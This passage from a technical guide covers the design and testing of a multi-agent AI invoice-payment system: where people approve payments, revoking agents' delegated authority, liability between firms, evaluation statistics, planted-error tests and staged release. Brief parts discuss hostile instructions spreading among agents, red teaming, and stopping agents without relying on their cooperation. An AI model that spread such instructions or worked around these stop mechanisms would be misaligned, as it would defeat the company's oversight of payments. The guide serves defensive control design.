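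Delegation between companies is the least settled part. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, another individual draft, Reece (2026) explains that existing methods assume a single trust domain, such as one organisation, and only a few handovers of authority. For now, the company can use OAuth for its own agents, but it has to agree with each supplier on how to express limits and keep records.

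### Where a person should approve

An employee should approve a payment after the system has fixed the amount and the account but before it sends the money, because these details may change after an earlier approval. The employee should see the values and their sources, not just an agent's summary. The approval should apply only to those values.

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work and requiring approval where mistakes are serious or hard to undo. The invoice system could pay listed suppliers automatically when the invoice matches the order, but an employee would have to approve a changed bank account or an amount above the limit. Zheng and Yang also distinguish missing evidence from false evidence. If a warehouse note is missing, the system can ask an employee, but if a signature is invalid, it should refuse the payment.

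Frequent requests cause *approval fatigue*, in which people start to agree without looking. Suppose a share p of payments is wrong, an employee catches a share d of the wrong ones, and each mistake costs L. A review then saves, on average,

p × d × L.

As an illustration, if 0.5% of 4,300-euro payments are wrong and an attentive employee catches 80% of those, each review saves 17.20 euros on average. If too many requests reduce the share caught to 10%, each review saves 2.15 euros, which may be less than the cost of the employee's time. Reviewing every payment can therefore protect the company less than reviewing only the risky ones.

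*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a trusted automated system could handle some of the flagged actions. A cheaper system may miss more, though. Any employee who approves payments needs the time and information to refuse. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", where an employee has no real control over the outcome and is there mainly to take the blame.

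### Stopping a whole group of agents

Switching off one agent may not stop the work it started. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed the plan, and that a queued action can outlast its approval. The company therefore needs a record of which agents belong to the same job. Chan and colleagues propose agent IDs that link each sub-agent to the agent that created it.

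The company can stop agents by withdrawing the grant of authority they depend on, instead of sending each agent an instruction to stop. Each delegation is an edge in a directed graph, running from the giver to the receiver. An agent keeps its authority only if a path of valid delegations connects it to a person who granted that authority. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that follows a similar rule. If the company cancels an investigation into a disputed invoice, the ledger agent loses the access it had for the dispute but can still process routine invoices under a separate grant. In an emergency, the company can withdraw every grant at once.

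Chan and colleagues also propose *agent channels*, which keep agents' traffic separate from people's. If hostile instructions were spreading among the agents, the company could block the agents' traffic to the bank while employees continued to pay urgent bills by hand.

Withdrawing a grant has no effect until some part of the system checks whether the grant is still valid. If the bank connection checks only a token's expiry date, a token that lasts 24 hours could still authorise a payment almost a day after the company withdrew the grant. The bank connection should therefore check the grant's current status before every transfer. Where that is impossible, tokens should last only minutes. Checking at the bank connection also means that stopping payments doesn't depend on the agents cooperating.

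Tomašev and colleagues suggest triggering such a stop automatically when monitoring detects suspicious behaviour. Someone then has to use the payment numbers to find out which transfers went through. The bank may be able to reverse some of them. Chan and colleagues caution that easy reversals could make users and developers less careful, because someone else bears part of the cost of their mistakes.

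### Who is responsible when the owners differ

AI agents are not legal persons, so a person or company has to answer for what they do. Chan and colleagues propose *identity binding*, which links an agent or its actions to a legal identity. An intermediary could keep that identity private and reveal it only when necessary, for example in a legal dispute.

Suppose the supplier's agent asks a haulier's agent whether a delivery was complete, gets a wrong answer and passes it on, and the company overpays. Under the approach of Tomašev and colleagues, responsibility follows the contracts. The company has no contract with the haulier, so it claims against the supplier. The supplier can't excuse itself by blaming the haulier, though it can then claim against the haulier. The supplier should check the haulier's answer and pass on the signed record.

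In longer chains, the original customer can't reasonably inspect every subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues propose *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. In practice, the agent's owner has to accept that liability, which does little to protect the customer if the owner can't pay.

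Existing law covers some of this. South and colleagues discuss *apparent authority*, a doctrine under which a representative's actions can bind a company if an outsider could reasonably believe the company had authorised them. If the company's purchasing agent has a private limit of 5,000 euros but orders goods for 8,000, the company might still have to pay. A signed delegation that states the limit would make it harder for the seller to claim ignorance. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how such doctrines will apply to AI agents. They also cite a Canadian case that Air Canada lost after denying liability for what its website's chatbot had told a customer.

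Agreed checks can also affect who bears a loss. Under a law that 49 US states have adopted, if one party skips an agreed security procedure that would have caught an error, the other may be able to avoid the error's consequences. The company and its suppliers could therefore write the phone check on changed bank accounts into their contracts.

### The cost of delays and narrow permissions

The computation is fast. In Zheng and Yang's test, producing and checking the whole record and completing the action took a median of 7 milliseconds, excluding network delays and model calls. Signing in takes longer. South and colleagues compare authorising an agent separately for each service to setting up a new email program, with one login after another. Waiting for a person can take hours, and the company may miss a discount for early payment.

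A narrow scope can also block legitimate work, because nobody knows every step in advance. The ledger agent may discover halfway through a dispute that it needs the haulier's delivery record, which its grant doesn't cover. Zhou and Zhang describe the difficulty as leaving room for discovery while limiting what can follow. Sometimes the agent can choose a plan that needs less authority, for example by analysing a document on the company's own computers instead of sending it to an outside service. Otherwise it has to ask for more authority. The company can log these requests and widen the scope if a reasonable one keeps coming up.

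It is unknown how often ordinary work would stop like this, because the 200 tasks that the prototype referred to a person were designed to need referral. Tomašev and colleagues expect competition on price and speed to give agents a reason to skip expensive checks, and want mandatory minimum checks for financial transactions. Narrow limits are usually worth the trouble for payments, because the company can pay a blocked invoice late but may never recover a wrong transfer. The company can set broader limits when an agent only needs to search the company's own delivery notes.

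## Testing the combination as a whole

Permissions limit how much money the invoice system can lose, but they don't show whether it pays the right bills or whether three agents do the job better than one. To find out, the company has to test the agents together. These tests are easy to misread because changing the arrangement of agents usually changes several other things too.

### Better teamwork or better tools?

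Suppose the three agents do better than a single agent on the same invoices. If the ledger agent can search the warehouse records and the single agent can't, the gain may come from the records. Ao and colleagues argue that many reported gains from multi-agent systems have this flaw, because the team also had more tools, more retrieved text or longer transcripts. In their test with fictional entities, the lookup tool produced a gain of 58 percentage points, which would have looked like a benefit of teamwork if only a team had received the tool.

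The choice of baseline can mislead too. On general-knowledge questions, two agents that searched Wikipedia and a third that combined their reports answered 89.8% correctly, while a single agent with Wikipedia answered 87.2%. But the single agent scored 90.7% without a search tool, so the team recovered only part of the accuracy lost by adding the tool. The team still scored 89.8% when one of the searchers used a database of academic papers instead of Wikipedia.

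A fair comparison therefore keeps the model, tools, prompts and questions the same and reports what each arrangement costs. Computing is harder to hold fixed, because the arrangement determines how much work the agents do. In the 260-configuration study described earlier, teams under an orchestrator took almost four times as many turns as single agents. Giving each arrangement the same computing budget shows whether the structure itself helps. A company choosing between two systems mostly needs to know which is worth buying, so it should compare them using the amount of computing each normally uses, but it should also check whether the cheaper system catches up when given the same budget as the other.

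### Five arrangements, one hundred forecasts

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed their forecasting experiment around this rule. They used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The outcomes became known between October 2025 and April 2026, after the training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. Every agent could look up a question's details and the history of its market price, which serves as the bettors' estimate of the probability. They turned off web search because its results vary between requests. The prompts differed only in the instructions for each role.

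The researchers compared five arrangements:

- three independent agents, whose forecasts the system combined
- three agents that debated for two rounds
- an orchestrator with three specialists
- a pipeline of research, analysis and forecasting
- three agents that had to keep revising until their forecasts were within 5 percentage points of each other or three rounds had passed (forced consensus).

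They scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*. For a forecast probability p and an outcome y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score is

(p − y)².

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On a question about the price of crude oil that resolved yes, the pipeline gave a probability of 85% and scored 0.0225, while the debating agents gave 12% and scored 0.774.

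An average Brier score combines two different skills. *Calibration* means that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. *Discrimination* means giving different forecasts to events that happen and events that don't. To separate them, the researchers sorted the forecasts into ten groups by probability. Let group k contain a share w(k) of the forecasts, with average forecast p(k) and a share o(k) of yes outcomes, and let o be the share of yes outcomes overall. Then the average score is approximately

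o(1 − o) + Σ w(k)(p(k) − o(k))² − Σ w(k)(o(k) − o)².

The first term depends only on the questions. Here 53% of the answers were yes, so it is 0.53 × 0.47 = 0.249. The second term is the calibration error, and the third is discrimination, which lowers the score. Someone who answered 53% to every question would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, so they would score 0.249.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Cost per question |
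|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Independent agents | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Forced consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |
| Market price | 0.152 | | | |

The pipeline leads because it was better calibrated, although the orchestrator and the independent agents discriminated slightly better. Forced consensus was worst on both measures. The paper's text gives the orchestrator the worst calibration and the pipeline the best discrimination, but its table contradicts both claims. Each group holds only about ten questions, so the figures in these two columns are rough.

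The distinction is useful for the invoice system if the ledger agent reports how confident it is in each match. If only 80% of the matches it reports at 95% confidence are right, the company can adjust the reported confidence or raise the threshold for payment. If right and wrong matches get the same confidence, no threshold will separate them, and the agent needs better evidence.

No arrangement beat the market price. The agents could see that price, so a program that copied it would have done at least as well as any arrangement, with almost no computation. The arrangements may still be useful, since agents without web search knew less about current events than the bettors did, but the result shows why a test needs a trivial baseline. The experiment also lacked a single-agent arrangement, so it doesn't show whether any of the five teams was better than one agent.

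The researchers deliberately let total computing vary, and the pipeline used 3.6 times as many tokens as the independent agents, so its small lead could come from the extra computing. They also report that no arrangement reached a safety limit of 12,000 tokens per question, which can't be right when the averages ranged from about 15,000 to 55,000. The costs are more useful to a buyer than the ranking. Debate and the orchestrator both cost more than independent agents and scored worse, while the pipeline cost 26 cents more and scored 0.006 higher, a difference that may be chance.

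### How many questions are enough?

With 100 questions, one unusual case can move the result. The debating agents' forecast on crude oil accounts for nearly half of the gap between debate and the pipeline (about 0.0075 of 0.017).

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. But comparing every pair of five arrangements takes ten tests. If none of the pairs truly differed and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005. The smallest p-value in the experiment was 0.075, for forced consensus against the orchestrator, so no pair met even the uncorrected threshold. A second method,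 which repeatedly resampled the questions, did distinguish forced consensus from three of the other four arrangements at the 95% level, but not at the 99% level.

Failing to find a difference is not evidence that the arrangements are equally good. The experiment may simply have been too small. When both systems answer the same questions, the number needed is roughly

n = (a + b)² σ² / δ².

Here δ is the true average difference between the systems, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference across questions. The value of a depends on the significance threshold, and b on the desired chance of detecting the difference. For a threshold of 0.005 and an 80% chance of detection, a + b is 2.81 + 0.84 = 3.65. The results for forced consensus and the orchestrator imply a σ of about 0.11 and a δ of about 0.02, so the formula gives about 400 questions.

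Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming the difference between two arrangements would take 387 to 483 questions for the four pairs that include forced consensus, and 1,120 to 2,514 for five others. Independent agents and the orchestrator differed by only 0.0002 on the questions that all five arrangements completed, and confirming a gap that small would take more than a million questions. These estimates assume that each true difference equals the observed one, which is optimistic for the largest gaps because they are usually partly luck. At the experiment's prices, running all five arrangements on 2,514 questions would cost about $2,760.

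The company can use the same formula for invoices. Suppose a single agent handles 95% correctly and the three-agent team handles 97%. If the team alone is right on 3% of invoices and the single agent alone on 1%, then σ² = 0.04 − 0.02² = 0.0396. With the usual threshold of 0.05, a + b is 2.80, and the company needs about 780 invoices. If it gave each system different invoices, it would need about 1,500 for each. Using the same invoices halves the number because their difficulty then affects both systems equally.

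### What to test before release

The company should run its tests with a simulated bank, starting with a single agent that has all the tools of the other three. It would not release this agent, because the agent could both read strangers' emails and move money, but comparing it with the three separate agents shows how much the separation raises or lowers accuracy. An ordinary program that pays only when the supplier, order number and amount match exactly can serve as a baseline. If that program already handles most invoices, the company only needs to judge the agents on the rest.

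Next, the company can test each interface alone. It sends the payment agent stored messages from the ledger agent, some correct and some that break the contract, and checks that the agent rejects the bad ones. A failure in this test has few possible causes, so it takes much less work to investigate than a failure in a full run.

Removing one agent at a time shows what each contributes. When the company removes the ledger agent, it should let the payment agent search the orders itself. Otherwise the test measures the loss of the records as well as the loss of the agent. The company should also plant errors in the test invoices, because ordinary invoices may contain too few. If the ledger agent catches a serious fault on one invoice in 500, a test of 100 ordinary invoices will miss its contribution 82% of the time. Removing safeguards one at a time can also make them look useless when they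 overlap. If the ledger agent and the bank connection both reject unknown accounts, a payment to one goes through only when both are removed.

### Planting an error and following it

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a simple way to plant an error. The tester alters a correct message from a successful run and lets the rest of the system continue. MAST's failure modes serve as a checklist of faults to cover. For invoice 2031, the company could change the ledger agent's amount from 4,300 to 4,800 euros, then record which agents repeat the error, which correct it, which report it, and whether the wrong amount reaches the simulated bank. The company also needs unaltered runs of the same invoice, because the system sometimes fails even when no error has been planted.

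The effect of a planted error depends heavily on where the tester puts it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran matched pairs of this kind with three Qwen models and six arrangements, on questions that require facts from several documents. An error in the text that all agents received lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. A company that alters only messages between agents will probably underestimate its risk, so it should also plant errors in the purchase orders and the supplier list.

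Arrangements that do about equally well on clean input can respond very differently to errors. With one Qwen model, scores for agents in a mesh, where messages flow between many pairs, fell from 38% to 8% when the shared text contained an error. Scores for agents in a feedback loop fell only from 34% to 28%. These scores are low by current standards, so the contrast matters more than the exact figures.

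Missing information deserves its own tests. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between agents in 15,882 runs, for example by delaying, damaging or withholding them. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. That share was 76.2% when only part of a message was missing. In the invoice system, the tester could delete the sentence in which a manager makes approval conditional on the warehouse's reply, leaving a message that still looks complete.

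Two mistakes can spoil the results. A run may end before it reaches the planted error, and counting that run as a success would make the system look more robust than it is. Zhou and colleagues therefore checked that each fault had reached the receiving agent. A language model used as a judge can also score runs wrongly. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a test in which one agent in a travel-planning team had false details in its instructions. If another agent wrote that its teammate had named the wrong destination, the judging model could count that warning as an error, which penalises behaviour the company wants.

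### Repeating the same run

Agents can behave differently each time they run, so one successful run proves little. If the system mishandles an invoice in 2% of runs, the company needs to run that invoice about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Planted-error tests also need repeating. Yu and colleagues found that estimates of how an agent responds to errors varied about a fifth as much when based on 100 measurements instead of five.

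Repeated runs can't replace a varied set of invoices, though. If the company runs n invoices k times each, the variance of its average result is

β/n + ω/(nk),

where β measures how much invoices differ from one another and ω how much runs of the same invoice differ. More runs reduce only the second term. Ao and colleagues report their single agent's 90.7% with a margin of 0.7 points, which treats 5,973 runs as separate questions. There were only 200 questions. If the model answered each one the same way every time, the margin for new questions of the same kind would be about 4 points.

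### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

When a test fails, the visible mistake is often far from its cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between the origin of an error and its symptom. In 26 of the runs, a second, unrelated fault contributed, so fixing only the first fault found can leave another in place.

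Which agent is responsible also depends on how responsibility is defined. Suppose the reader agent misreads an amount and the ledger agent, whose job is to compare it with the order, lets it through. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest step that caused the failure, which is the reader's misreading. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose the step at which the failure became inevitable, which is the ledger agent's missed check. The company should probably fix both. Even with a shared definition, Chen and colleagues' human experts did not always agree, scoring 0.72 for agreement on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect.

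Both studies tested whether language models can do this work.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, traces of about 9 steps, Opus 5 | 67% | 51% |
| The same traces, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% |
| Traces of about 29 steps, Opus 5 | 82% | 36% |
| The same traces, GPT-5.6 Terra | 68% | 36% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | 66% | 30% |
| The same failures, without inputs or system details | 54% | 17% |
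| Full traces, with the option of re-running the system | 67% | 33% |

These results are far better than guessing, which would find the right step in a 29-step trace about 3% of the time, but they are not accurate enough to determine which agent to change. The percentages in the first four rows are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long traces, so one or two cases could account for a difference of a few points in those rows. Chen and colleagues used older models, and their figures come from tests in which the model also received the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy on full traces fell to 59% for identifying the right agent and 26% for identifying the right step.

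Zheng and colleagues also found that small open-weight models contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. On short traces, Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14% of the time, but a simple classifier using the model's internal activity identified it 48% of the time. The method needs access to the model's internals and a set of labelled failures, so most companies can't use it with commercial models.

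Better records are a more practical improvement, since Chen and colleagues' method lost almost half its accuracy on steps when inputs and system details were missing. The company should store each step's complete input and output, each tool call with its arguments and result, and the prompts, tools and model versions in use. A log of the agents' messages alone would not show that the ledger agent never received the warehouse note.

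In tests, the company can also compare a failed run with a normal run of the same task. Yu and colleagues measure how much each agent's work got worse, then subtract the part it inherited from the agents before it:

r(v) = Δ(v) − Σ w(v, u) Δ(u).

Here Δ(v) is the decline in agent v's work, the sum covers the agents u that send it messages, and each weight w(v, u) estimates how much of u's decline v normally inherits. The agent with the largest r is the first one to check. When the researchers disabled one agent, this method identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest decline.

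A suspicion is worth confirming by experiment, so the company replaces the suspect message with a correct one and runs the remaining steps several times. If the payments are now right, the message contributed to the error, and if they are still wrong, another fault is active.

### Releasing the system in stages

Tests on old invoices can't cover everything, because suppliers change their habits and fraudsters adapt. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, with more exposure to possible harm at each stage. They combine simulations, data from real use, comparison against baselines, and *red teaming*, in which testers try to make the system fail. Each method misses different problems, so a conclusion that several methods support is more trustworthy than one good score.

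The invoice system could go through these stages, with limits that the company adjusts to its own finances.

| Stage | What the agents do | Money at risk | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Process old invoices with a simulated bank | None | Better results than the baselines; planted errors stopped |
| Shadow running | Process new invoices while employees pay them as before | None | No wrong payment among 600 invoices |
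| Approved payments | Prepare real payments, each of which an employee approves | Mistakes that the employee misses | Employees catch most planted errors |
| Small automatic payments | Pay up to 200 euros to listed suppliers, at most 50 times a day | 10,000 euros a day | Few disputes, all traceable to a cause |
| Normal operation | Pay within the full grant of authority | Up to the grant's limits | Continued sampling |

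If 600 randomly chosen invoices produce no wrong payment, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.5%. That may still be too high for large payments, so the next stage requires an employee's approval and the one after it keeps a low limit. During the approval stage, the company can mix in a few payments that it knows are wrong and that the bank connection will block. The share that employees catch shows whether their approval helps prevent wrong payments. The company should also decide in advance what sends the system back a stage, since it will be tempted to explain away a failure once the agents are saving money.

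### When one agent's model changes

Replacing the ledger agent's model creates a new combination, even if the prompts and permissions stay the same. The payment agent now receives messages that are worded differently and leave out different things. The new system may score better on clean invoices without handling errors any better. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the largest Qwen model was the most accurate in every arrangement, yet its teams lost 21 to 33 points when the shared text was wrong.

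A new model is also unlikely to fix failures caused by a bad connection between agents. In runs where Zhou and colleagues had disrupted a message, switching models fixed between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failures. Switching to a flat arrangement, in which the evidence could often reach the deciding agent by another route, fixed 19% to 27%. If the company's failures come from a missing warehouse note, it should fix the note's route before paying for a stronger model.

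After the change, the company should retest the interfaces on both sides of the ledger agent, repeat the test with planted errors, and run the old and new systems on the same invoices. It can skip the closure check if the new model gives the agent no new capability. It should also check whether the reader and ledger agents now make mistakes on the same invoices more often, especially if they now share a model.

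A better average can hide new failures. Suppose the old system handled 950 of 1,000 invoices correctly and the new one handles 965. That gain of 15 may combine 30 corrected errors with 15 new ones. Someone should read the 15 new errors before the release, because one new type of mistake on large payments can cost more than 30 small corrections save. The new system should then go through shadow running again, with the old one ready to take over.

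Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the company should use a fixed version where possible. Otherwise, it can run a small set of invoices with known answers every day and go back to requiring employee approval if the results change.
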